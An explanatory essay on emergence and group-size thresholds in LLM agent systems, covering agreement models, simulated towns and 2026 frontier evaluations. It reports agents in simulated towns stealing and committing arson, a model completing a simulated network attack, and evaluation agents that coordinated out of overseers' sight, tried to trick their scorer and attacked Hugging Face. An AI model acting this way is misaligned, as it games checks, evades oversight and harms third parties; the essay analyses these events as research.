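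In another simulation, the team started with 150 Llama 3 70B agents. Whenever a group failed to agree unanimously, the program put the supporters of each letter into separate groups and started again. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree, and a group of 25 agreed quickly. The experimenters wrote the splitting rule, so the simulation shows which groups could agree, but not that agents would leave a group over a disagreement.

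### The equation of a magnet

Physicists who study opinions often write the two sides of such a choice as +1 and −1, according to *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). The average opinion, m, is then the number of agents supporting the first letter minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. If 30 of 50 agents support k and 20 support z, m is 0.2. It is 0 when the group is evenly split, and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees.

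De Marzo and colleagues measured how likely an agent was to choose the first letter at each value of m, and fitted a curve:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape. The number β, which the team called the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. When β is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either option. When β is very large, it joins even the slightest majority.

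Suppose that 60 per cent of a large group supports k. If the next agent chooses k with a probability below 60 per cent, the majority tends to shrink, and if the probability is above 60 per cent, it tends to grow. The group settles where the probability equals the share that already supports k. That share is (1 + m)/2, so the condition simplifies to

m = tanh(βm)

One can solve this equation by guessing m, putting the guess into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. With β at 1.5, a first guess of 0.5 gives 0.64, 0.74 and then 0.80, and the values settle at 0.86. With β at 0.8, the same guess gives 0.38, 0.29 and then 0.23, and the values shrink towards 0.

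| Majority force β | Chance of choosing a letter that 60% support | Average opinion where the group settles | Final split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 58% | 0 | 50–50 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 0.86 | 93–7 |
| 2.5 | 73% | 0.986 | 99.3–0.7 |

The threshold is at β = 1. For small m, tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm, so a slight majority grows only if β is above 1. As β rises past 1, the final majority increases steeply but without a jump. At β = 1.1, a large group settles at a split of about 75–25.

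The same equations describe the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet. Each atom in this model has a spin that points up or down, and every spin affects every other equally, whereas in the Ising lattice each spin affects only its neighbours. A spin has less energy when it points the same way as the majority, but heat makes spins flip at random. In suitable units, the energy is −m for a spin that points up and +m for one that points down, and the probability that it points up is

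e^(βm) / (e^(βm) + e^(−βm))

This is the formula for P(m) written another way, and it has the same form as the one for the share of time a small water cluster spends frozen. In a magnet, β is the inverse of the temperature, so it falls as the metal gets hotter. When β drops below 1, the spins no longer line up, much as iron stops being a permanent magnet above about 770 °C.

Giordano De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that every model followed the same law and that only one number differed between them. In the preprint, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the curve and tended to go against small majorities. Llama 3 70B followed a very different curve with two of the five alternative prompt wordings the team tested. Many ways of choosing unreliably between two options also produce an S-shaped curve, so a good fit does not mean that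 agents and atoms have much else in common.

Anyone who has measured β can use the formula to calculate where the group will settle without simulating it, so this behaviour is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

### Why unanimity is harder than a majority

De Marzo and colleagues counted a group as coordinated only if every agent chose the same letter. This test is much stricter than requiring a stable majority, and it produces a second threshold that depends on group size.

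They derived this threshold from the size of the random fluctuations in m, but a simpler argument gives the same formula. When β is about 2 or more, the share of agents in the minority is roughly e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment, and this number falls to one when

β = (ln N)/2

For 50 agents the threshold is 1.96, and for 1,000 it is 3.45. Above it, a group soon becomes unanimous, and each agent is then unlikely to change because the list it sees is unanimous. The time to reach unanimity grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, so going from 100 agents to 1,000 adds about as much time as going from 10 to 100.

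Below the threshold, a group becomes unanimous only when every agent happens to side with the majority at the same time. Suppose each agent does so 93 per cent of the time, as it would at β = 1.5. If the agents are treated as independent, the chance that all 50 agree is 0.93⁵⁰, or about 3 per cent, so it should happen before long. For 500 agents, the chance is less than one in a thousand trillion. A group of 500 therefore keeps its large majority but will practically never become unanimous.

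The same arithmetic made GPT-3's accuracy on long sums look poor. With β at 2.5, a group of 1,000 agents would split about 993 to 7 and still not count as coordinated. If the order parameter were the size of the majority instead, the same group would look almost perfectly ordered.

### How large the groups could be

For most of the models, β was lower in larger groups, while the β needed for unanimity rises with group size. The critical size is the group size at which the two values are equal. De Marzo and colleagues estimated it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000. Öz gives the same figures for the version published in *Science Advances*.

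The evidence is thinner for the largest groups, because long prompts to commercial models are expensive. The team ran five simulations at most sizes to measure how long groups took to agree, but for GPT-4 Turbo they ran three with 500 agents and only one with 1,000. Their timing results do not include Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They inferred that it has no limit below 1,000 agents because its majority force was still well above 3.45 at that size.

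The team also used old model versions, dating from 2023 and the first half of 2024. The newest was about two years old when the journal published the results.

More capable models generally had larger critical sizes. The critical size grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, the English exam that Du and colleagues used. The amount of text a model can process at once predicted its majority force less well. The team also compared the models with people, who are thought to maintain stable relationships with about 200 others, a much-debated estimate known as Dunbar's number. But maintaining 200 relationships is a different task from agreeing on a letter, so it is hard to conclude from this comparison that GPT-4 Turbo coordinates better than people do.

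Adding agents destroyed order in this experiment, whereas Pharaoh's ants formed a trail only when a colony had several hundred members. The effects were opposite because no ant has to keep track of the whole colony, but each language-model agent had to read a longer list as its group grew. Föllmer and Kirman's model of ants at two food sources is closer to the experiment, since its small colonies gather at one source and its large ones use both.

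### A limit in the single agent

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argued that the critical size comes from how well a single agent perceives a slight majority in a long list. The magnet equation, m = tanh(βm), does not contain the group size N, so it cannot by itself explain why a majority would disappear as a group grows. If a majority does disappear, β, which is a property of the individual agent, must have fallen below 1.

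Itkin gave six models the original prompt, varying the length of the list and the size of the majority. When three quarters of the list supported one letter, an agent always chose that letter, even with the longest lists. When the majority was slight, some models followed it less reliably as the list grew. This decline did not appear in Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, two newer models that write out their reasoning, or in DeepSeek-chat, whose β stayed at about 1.9.

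To test this explanation, Itkin added the number of supporters of each letter to GPT-4o's prompt, so the model no longer had to count them from the list. With this change, β no longer fell as groups got larger. The extra sentence also made the prompt longer, but it is hard to see why length alone would have this effect.

De Marzo and colleagues had considered and rejected a similar explanation. They gave the models plain lists of letters and asked which letter was more common. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 per cent of the time on lists of 501 letters, even when neither letter made up more than 60 per cent of the list. Yet it could not follow the majority in a group of 50. They concluded that the social wording of the prompt, rather than an inability to count, caused the effect.

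These results can be reconciled. Itkin also asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, and β did not fall as the list got longer. So GPT-4o can find a slight majority when asked to look for one, but seems to do so less reliably when asked for its own opinion. The name "perception limit" is therefore slightly misleading, because the model can perceive the majority but doesn't always use it. Itkin's main point still holds, because researchers can measure the weakness by prompting a single agent.

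The two sets of critical sizes differ greatly, mainly because Itkin looked for the size at which β falls to 1 and the majority disappears, while De Marzo and colleagues looked for the size at which unanimity becomes impractical.

| Model | Limit for unanimity (De Marzo and colleagues) | Limit for any lasting majority (Itkin) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | About 30 (Llama 3) | About 1,600 (Llama 3.3) |
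| GPT-4o | About 80 | About 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | About 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None found up to 1,000 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-chat | Not tested | None |

DeepSeek-chat's critical size depends on how the term is defined. With β fixed at 1.9, a group of any size keeps a majority of about 97 per cent, which is why Itkin lists no limit. But the formula for unanimity gives a critical size of e^(2 × 1.9), or about 45 agents. So a model can have a finite critical size in the original sense even if its agents read long lists as well as short ones.

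The figures in the last column are not very reliable. Itkin acknowledges that the method overestimates β in small groups, and he used a newer version of Llama than the original study did. He also cites that study as finding a limit of about 50 for Llama 3 and none for GPT-4o, but its 2025 version gives 30 and 80.

A researcher could estimate the group size at which agreement would fail by testing one agent on lists of many lengths, without running a group. Someone who knew only that each agent tends to follow the majority would probably expect groups of any size to agree. Nobody seems to have recorded a forecast before the experiment. In AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, De Marzo says the team was surprised by how precisely the agents followed the majority, not that they followed it.

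### When a group reverses its members' preference

Testing a single agent can lead to the wrong conclusion about a group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and never sees the whole group.

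The team tested four models on 11 pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman". They recorded which word an agent preferred before it interacted with others. Groups sometimes strengthened this preference, and sometimes developed one that single agents lacked. For "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences, but groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents on "his". Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" on their own, but in groups of six or more they tended to settle on "gay".

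Larger groups were also more predictable. In small groups, chance could decide which word won, but above a certain size every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Nearly all the groups reached agreement, and the exceptions were large Llama groups with two of the word pairs. This result differs sharply from that of the experiment with k and z, perhaps because an agent that remembers only five meetings has no more to read in a group of 10,000 than in a group of ten.

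Flint and colleagues could study such large groups because they did not have to run a language model for every agent. With two words and five remembered meetings, an agent can have at most 1,365 different histories. The team measured how likely the model was to choose each word after every possible history, stored the results in a table, and used it to simulate the groups. The simulations closely matched the behaviour of groups of real language-model agents.

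An observer who knows only an agent's first choice would therefore be wrong about many of the groups. Testing single agents is still enough to predict what a group will do, if the tests also cover how an agent responds to the others. With the full table of results, an observer can calculate what even a large group will do, including when it will go against its members' initial preference.

### Knowing how agents are connected

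In the experiment with letters, each agent saw the choices of the whole group. Itkin argued that a single average describes a group well in such cases, with random errors that shrink as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. When agents see only their neighbours, knowing how one agent responds is not enough to predict the outcome, which also depends on who is connected to whom.

In Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents that researchers at Stanford University published in 2023, news of a party spread by word of mouth to 13 agents, five of whom attended. Itkin measured how readily agents running on another model passed on such an invitation, then simulated the town with a much simpler program. When each agent had about six acquaintances, the news reached an average of 11.4 agents, of whom 4.5 attended. It reached about seven agents when each had four acquaintances and about 19 when each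 had ten. When every agent could talk to every other, it reached all 25.

Itkin did not have the town's actual network of acquaintances, so the close match at six could be partly luck. But the simulations show why someone who had tested every agent in Smallville could still badly misjudge how far the news would travel. Itkin also simulated a stock market whose traders tended to copy one another. Extreme price changes became common only when each trade had a large enough effect on the price, which is a property of the market, not the traders.

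Itkin is an independent researcher, and other groups have not yet checked this work. Itkin recorded predictions for several of the experiments but filed them together with the results, so readers cannot confirm from the record that the predictions came first.

### Five simulated towns

Agents in a more realistic simulation have memories, goals and many possible actions, so it is much harder to measure how one agent responds to every situation. *Emergence World*, from the enterprise AI startup Emergence AI, describes five simulated towns of ten agents each. Each simulation was planned to last 15 days (Fortune, 2026).

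The agents had roles such as engineer, scientist and conflict mediator, and had to earn energy to survive. They could take more than 120 kinds of action, including talking, voting, stealing and committing arson, although the rules forbade theft, violence and deception. Every town had the same roles, rules and starting conditions, and differed only in which models its agents ran on.

| Model | Recorded crimes | What happened to the agents |
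|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes were still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town collapsed after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within seven days |
| A mixture | 352 | Seven died |

These figures come from one run of each town. Emergence AI says it ran each version "several times" and that the general outcome was consistent, but it does not report the number of runs or the results of the others. One run cannot show how much the number of crimes varies by chance, although chance alone seems unlikely to explain the difference between 0 and 683.

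The company also claims that societies of agents reach "tipping points", at which coordination either succeeds completely or collapses at once. Its figures give this little support. Every town had ten agents and the company did not vary any quantity gradually, so there is no control parameter in which to look for a threshold. The Gemini town averaged about 46 crimes a day for 15 days without collapsing. The Grok town's rate was almost the same, so the large difference in their totals is mostly due to how long each town lasted. The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crimes, and died because they did not do what they needed to survive.

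In the mixed town, Claude agents committed crimes, including theft, although agents running on the same model committed none in a town of their own. Emergence AI concludes that safety is a property of the whole group of agents as well as of the single model. This is plausible, since Flint and colleagues found that interaction could reverse an agent's initial preference in a much simpler game. But the company published only one mixed run, and says it does not present its findings as causal claims about the models. It also suggests that mixing models may have limited the disorder, because crimes levelled off at 352. However, seven of the ten agents were dead by then, which would have reduced crime whatever models the survivors ran on.

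## What frontier systems did in 2026 that was not foreseen

The agents in these simulations made simple choices or lived in invented towns. In 2026, developers' most capable models also twice did things their testers did not expect. In April, a model from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, completed a simulated attack on a computer network that no earlier model had finished. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

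### A simulated attack of 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network is easier to attack than many real ones because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended company.

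A newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 could be chance. A model with a 45 per cent chance of finishing each attempt would finish three or fewer out of ten about a quarter of the time, and six or more about a quarter of the time. Results on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, are better evidence of improvement, because the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had finished it before.

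### How much the scoring explains

An attempt counts as finished only if every step succeeds, so this score can exaggerate a gradual improvement, as it does for long sums. If the 32 steps are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the share of attempts that finish is p³².

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Attempts that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
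| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 96.3% | 18.3 | 30% |
| 98.4% | 24.9 | 60% |

On these assumptions, a model can increase its finishing rate from 30 to 60 per cent by raising its success rate on each step by about two percentage points.

Real steps are not equally hard. Cooling Tower has only seven, according to *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two simulations. A model would need a success rate of 84 per cent per step to finish it 30 per cent of the time, but the same version of Mythos would need 98.4 per cent per step to match its result on the longer test.

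AISI also counted the steps each model completed. The first version of Mythos averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If the steps were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 would finish about 22 per cent of the time and would have a 9 per cent chance of finishing none of ten attempts. Opus finished none, so the pass-or-fail score probably overstates how far behind it was. Six extra steps are still a large improvement, but AISI did not forecast this average, so we can't tell how far 22 was above what it would have expected.

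The result also depends on how many tokens a model may use. AISI's paper reports that performance rose with the logarithm of the computation spent on an attempt, so each tenfold increase in computation added about the same amount. Mythos was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. A model that fails with one budget might finish with a larger one. But larger budgets don't explain the whole improvement. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that newer models completed more of the attack than older ones with the same number of tokens.

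### A break in the trend

AISI's claim that progress had exceeded its earlier trends comes from a separate set of shorter tasks. For each model, AISI estimated a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

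The tasks are pass-or-fail, but this need not produce a jump in the time horizon. Suppose a model has a small, constant chance *f* of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. Its chance of completing a task of *T* minutes is then e^(−fT), which is 80 per cent when

T = 0.22/f

Halving the rate of mistakes therefore doubles the horizon. A 16-minute horizon corresponds to a 1.4 per cent chance of a fatal mistake per minute, and an eight-hour horizon to about 0.05 per cent. If the horizon suddenly grows faster, the rate of mistakes must also have started to fall faster.

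The break therefore probably reflects a real improvement, but its size is uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six on every attempt, so AISI could tell that the model's horizon was long but not how long. AISI also said it was unclear whether the two models marked the start of a faster trend or an isolated break.

There is some evidence of faster progress outside cybersecurity. In the document it published with the model, Anthropic (2026) described a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many tests. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the improvement also appears on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A single scoring rule is less likely to cause a jump in such an index than in one 32-step test. But the index measures general ability, so it cannot confirm that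 progress in cyberattacks had accelerated.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Mythos had no training on security tasks, and this skill came from its training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. The skill would count as emergent under Chalmers's purpose-based definition if attacking networks was not among Anthropic's goals. It was not hard to foresee, though, because understanding code well makes it easier to find flaws in it. AISI had tracked such skills since 2023 and kept building harder tests, but the skills improved faster than it had estimated.

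These results do not locate a threshold in the model's parts, because AISI compared models by release date, and a newer model may differ from an older one in size, data and training method at once. Without knowing which of these changed, nobody outside the companies can tell which control parameter mattered.

### How separate agents became a group

The Hugging Face incident began with a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

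On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. These 700 were not typical of the agents OpenAI launched. If it launched 20,000 in total, the 1,200 who used the board were only 6 per cent of them, and most of those had reached it because they were stuck.

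METR classified about 37,000 messages as sharing information or ideas, 19,000 as questions or requests, and 3,800 as coordination. Agents invented ways to organise themselves. Two agents separately set up personal mailboxes, and others later copied the idea. Some agents posted "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop others from interfering with shared work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing messages cryptographically. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was running, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

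The group's main project was to trick the program that scored the test. Agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

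The agents sometimes undid each other's work, and some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. Refusals were rare. METR found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it.

METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records because there were too many for people to read in the time available. Agents running on that model had taken part in the incident, and METR warned that its analysis probably contained undetected errors. The counts are therefore approximate, and the explanations of why agents acted as they did are even less certain.

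### What OpenAI had expected

OpenAI's technical report lists "unexpected coordination among evaluation workloads" among the causes of the incident, but some OpenAI staff had already seen agents communicate. Agents began leaving notes for one another during training in May, and an internal team noticed message-board activity later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced an alert on 27 June to an earlier message board and decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July, OpenAI erased that board while repairing its systems, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know that the board existed or how much it mattered. Whether the later coordination was foreseeable therefore depends on whose knowledge within OpenAI one considers.

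OpenAI also had information about the model that could have served as a warning. It trains models to delegate work to one another through an official tool, and it believes this taught them to collaborate even without the tool. It reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model only after the attack, and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant while serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it had not applied such monitoring to these evaluations.

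METR had anticipated something of this general kind. In February and March 2026 it assessed the most capable internal models of four companies, including OpenAI. URIBurner's summary of that assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, says METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" but could not make them very robust against efforts to shut them down. This is more specific than a general worry about AI, but far from a forecast that hundreds of agents in separate tests would find one another and attack another company.

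### What tests of single agents would have shown

Testers could have found some of this behaviour by giving a single agent an impossible task and watching what it tried. OpenAI's review found that during training the model had increasingly probed the systems around it, especially when its usual tools failed. Agents also rarely gave up. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A short test might have missed the problem, because agents that spent more effort on reasoning were more likely to end up on the board.

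However, an agent tested alone has no messages to respond to. METR had a model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Each agent could have more than one reason. Ninety-seven were interested in the scorer, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. METR had no time to check these classifications closely, but they suggest that most agents had a reason of their own to join once somebody had found a way in, though one agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

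On 11 July, the share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose within hours from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent, after one agent confirmed that it could obtain data from Hugging Face. The rise looks like a threshold in the size of the group, in which each agent that joins draws in others. But the agents may have been responding separately to the same news, as people do when they all leave a building because an alarm sounds.

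Researchers could distinguish these explanations by showing a single agent copies of the message board that differ only in how many other agents have joined. If the agent joins more often when more others have, it is following the group. Flint and colleagues took a similar approach when they measured an agent's response to every possible history. METR could not run this test on the research model because OpenAI had withdrawn the model even from its own researchers.

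Even a complete record of when an agent joins would not show what the group can achieve. Suppose an attack needs three separate discoveries, and each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of making each one. An agent working alone must make all three, but a group that shares its results succeeds if at least one member makes each discovery. The chance that a group of *N* agents succeeds is (1 − 0.999^N)³.

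| Number of agents | Chance that at least one succeeds alone | Chance that the group succeeds by sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 25% |
| 3,000 | 3 in a million | 86% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a group can become capable of something as it grows through a fairly narrow range of sizes, even though its members do not change. Only watching single agents fail would give little reason to expect the group to succeed, but someone who had measured the chance of each discovery and knew that the agents could share results could calculate that range in advance.

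METR thinks the real group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted their answers and stopped running, when a lone agent could no longer have used it. METR acknowledged that the difficulty of other goals was hard to judge without further experiments, and that some of the coordination may have distracted agents instead of helping them.

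Neither METR nor OpenAI reported the comparison that would settle this, in which the same model attempts the same tasks with the same total number of tokens but no way to communicate. Repeating the tasks with connected groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents would show whether attacks become more likely gradually or above a certain group size. The experimenters would also have to keep the agents' instructions fixed, because OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT. The experimenters could use a sealed network and a different model, since METR notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too.

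## Whether the comparison holds and whether a threshold has been passed

Nobody has published an experiment of that kind, so it is still unclear whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face passed a threshold in group size. Other cases are clearer, and the table describes eight of them in the same terms, from water molecules to the events of 2026.

| Case | Components | Control parameter | Order parameter | Sharp or gradual | Foreseen | Explained since |
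|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt, water and ice | Atoms and molecules | Number of water molecules | Share of clusters frozen | Gradual in small clusters, sharp in a visible drop | Roughly | Yes |
| Ant trails | Ants that lay and follow scent | Colony size | Extra ants at the feeder | Fairly sharp | No forecast on record | Largely |
| Rule 110 | Cells and an eight-entry rule | None | Whether a given pattern appears | No threshold | Impossible in general | Yes, by proof |
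| Addition in GPT-3 | Training recipe and smaller models | Number of parameters | Share of sums fully correct | Steep, but smoother with partial credit | Only with the 13-billion-parameter model | Partly |
| Grokking | Training recipe, then weights | Training steps | Accuracy on new sums | Sharp | No | The method, but not all of the delay |
| Emergent misalignment | Original model and fine-tuning examples | Training steps or share of bad examples | Share of misaligned answers | Varies between experiments | No | Partly |
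| Agreement among agents | Single agents | Group size | Whether all agree | Steep for unanimity, gradual for a majority | No forecast on record | Largely |
| Frontier systems in 2026 | Models, or agents in a group | Not isolated | Attack steps completed, or agents joining | Unclear | Partly | Partly |

Suddenness and surprise often occur separately. Rule 110 has no threshold, yet no method can predict all of its behaviour. Water freezes abruptly, as everyone expects. Among the AI cases, only grokking was both clearly sudden and clearly unforeseen. The evidence that specialists were surprised is strongest for emergent misalignment, but it appeared abruptly only in some experiments.

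Researchers have explained the most about systems where they could measure how each part responds and calculate the rest, such as ants, a one-layer network, or agents that choose between two letters. They have explained less about systems that include a large model, whose possible responses nobody can list. This may be partly because large models are new. GPT-3 is only six years old, whereas chemists waited more than 80 years after Mill's book for a theory of the chemical bond.

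The table cannot show how common thresholds are, because people mostly study cases that surprised them and seldom those where a skill improved about as fast as expected. Where no forecast is on record, perhaps nobody tried to make one.

### Anderson on size

Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that someone who knows the laws can work out everything that follows from them. Physicists can often trace a material's behaviour back to the laws once they have seen it, but predicting the behaviour from the laws is much harder. Some metals, for example, lose all electrical resistance when very cold, and physicists knew all the laws needed to explain this about 30 years before they explained it.

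Anderson used molecules to show how size affects behaviour. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass between the hydrogens, which turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had seen it flip. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never turns into its mirror image. Physicists use the term "broken symmetry" for the way a large molecule stays in one form even though the laws of physics are the same for both.

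The same laws govern all four molecules, and only the rate of flipping differs, so the threshold depends on how long someone watches. A molecule that flips once an hour looks fixed to someone who watches for only a second. Anderson thought that such changes, like freezing, become mathematically sharp only in infinitely large systems.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* cites Anderson's essay to support the expectation that large networks may reorganise abruptly. The paper also cites earlier findings of abrupt collective changes in symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules instead of trained networks. Anderson was more cautious. He thought there might be no useful parallel between complexity in simple physical systems and complexity in biology or culture, except that in both it is far easier to take a system apart than to derive its behaviour from the parts.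 His argument is a good reason to expect that a model's behaviour will be hard to infer from its weights, but a much weaker reason to expect that behaviour to change suddenly at a particular size.

### Steinhardt's case for qualitative change

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, applied Anderson's idea to AI in 2022. He defined emergence as "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale", a definition quoted by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. He used the term "phase transition" only for such changes that are also sharp.

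Steinhardt began with examples from outside AI. A little uranium does nothing special, but a large amount packed closely together starts a nuclear reaction. Small molecules cannot carry a genome, but DNA can. A single water molecule is not wet. A motorway trip that takes 15 minutes with 10,000 cars on the road might take more than an hour with 20,000.

These examples show that growth can change what a system does, but most do not show that the change is sudden. Each position in a strand of DNA holds one of four units, so a strand of ten units has about a million possible sequences, and every extra unit multiplies that number by four. The growth is equally steady at every length, although a given organism needs a genome of some minimum length. Uranium does have a sharp threshold, but physicists can calculate it in advance, as they can for Turing's atomic pile. A threshold in size can therefore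 be predictable from the parts.

Steinhardt then gave four examples from AI. Cheap storage made it practical to learn from large collections of data in the 1990s, and faster computers made deep neural networks practical around 2015. In 2020, GPT-3 picked up tasks from a few examples, and in 2021 researchers discovered grokking. He inferred from these dates that trends in AI would break increasingly often. The first two examples, however, concern which methods were practical for researchers, not how one kind of system changed as it grew. He also acknowledged that he might have chosen his examples selectively and given too much weight to recent ones.

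Because four examples are so few, he looked at other sciences to judge how common such changes are. He thought biology was the closest comparison, since evolution, like training, puts simple parts together in complicated ways. For instance, a fruit fly's eye has about 16,000 cells, and its vision is close to the minimum needed to detect objects. The comparison makes it reasonable to expect that some abilities need a large network, but a developer cannot use it to work out which abilities or how large a network.

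Steinhardt's forecasting contests are a small test of whether surprises are becoming more common. CSET reports that researchers asked in 2021 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022. Their 2022 forecasts for the following year were much more accurate. Two years are too few to establish a trend, but the results do not suggest that progress was becoming harder to predict.

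### Havlík's general principle

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Vladimír Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that neural networks follow the same principle of emergence as physical, chemical and biological systems. Many similar parts interact, and the whole gains abilities that none of them has. For example, a network can recognise cats even though each of its neurons only adds up its inputs and passes on a result.

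The interactions must be nonlinear, meaning that the parts' joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. If every layer of a network only multiplied its input by fixed numbers, extra layers would add nothing, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. Networks avoid this by applying a nonlinear function at each layer, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

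Nonlinear systems can also be extremely sensitive to their starting conditions. Havlík cites a study in which changing one starting weight by a ten-billionth could affect training as much as replacing all the starting weights. He thinks training a network is probably the only way to find out which abilities it will acquire.

An ability can be predictable even when its details are not. All five networks that learned modular addition used the same method, but whether some other networks learned a skill at all depended on chance. Researchers therefore have to test each skill separately to see whether it depends on chance.

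Havlík also sees no satisfactory way, even in principle, to deduce from a description of each neuron's activity how a network generalises. The work on modular addition counts against this, since formulas could replace most of the units in one part of that network. Nobody has done anything similar for a whole language model, so his claim may still be true of language models in practice.

He is also only partly right to argue that transitions in nature depend on quantities such as temperature, and that a large number of parts is merely a precondition. This is true of freezing water, but the number of parts can also be a control parameter in nature, as it can in AI. Hydrogen chloride dissociates when more water molecules join it, and Pharaoh's ants form trails when there are more ants.

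### What Krakauer and colleagues require

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that most claims about emergence in AI have little to do with what the word means in the study of complex systems. To establish emergence, they want evidence that the network has organised itself in a new way that allows a simpler description, not just a surprising score or a sudden rise in one.

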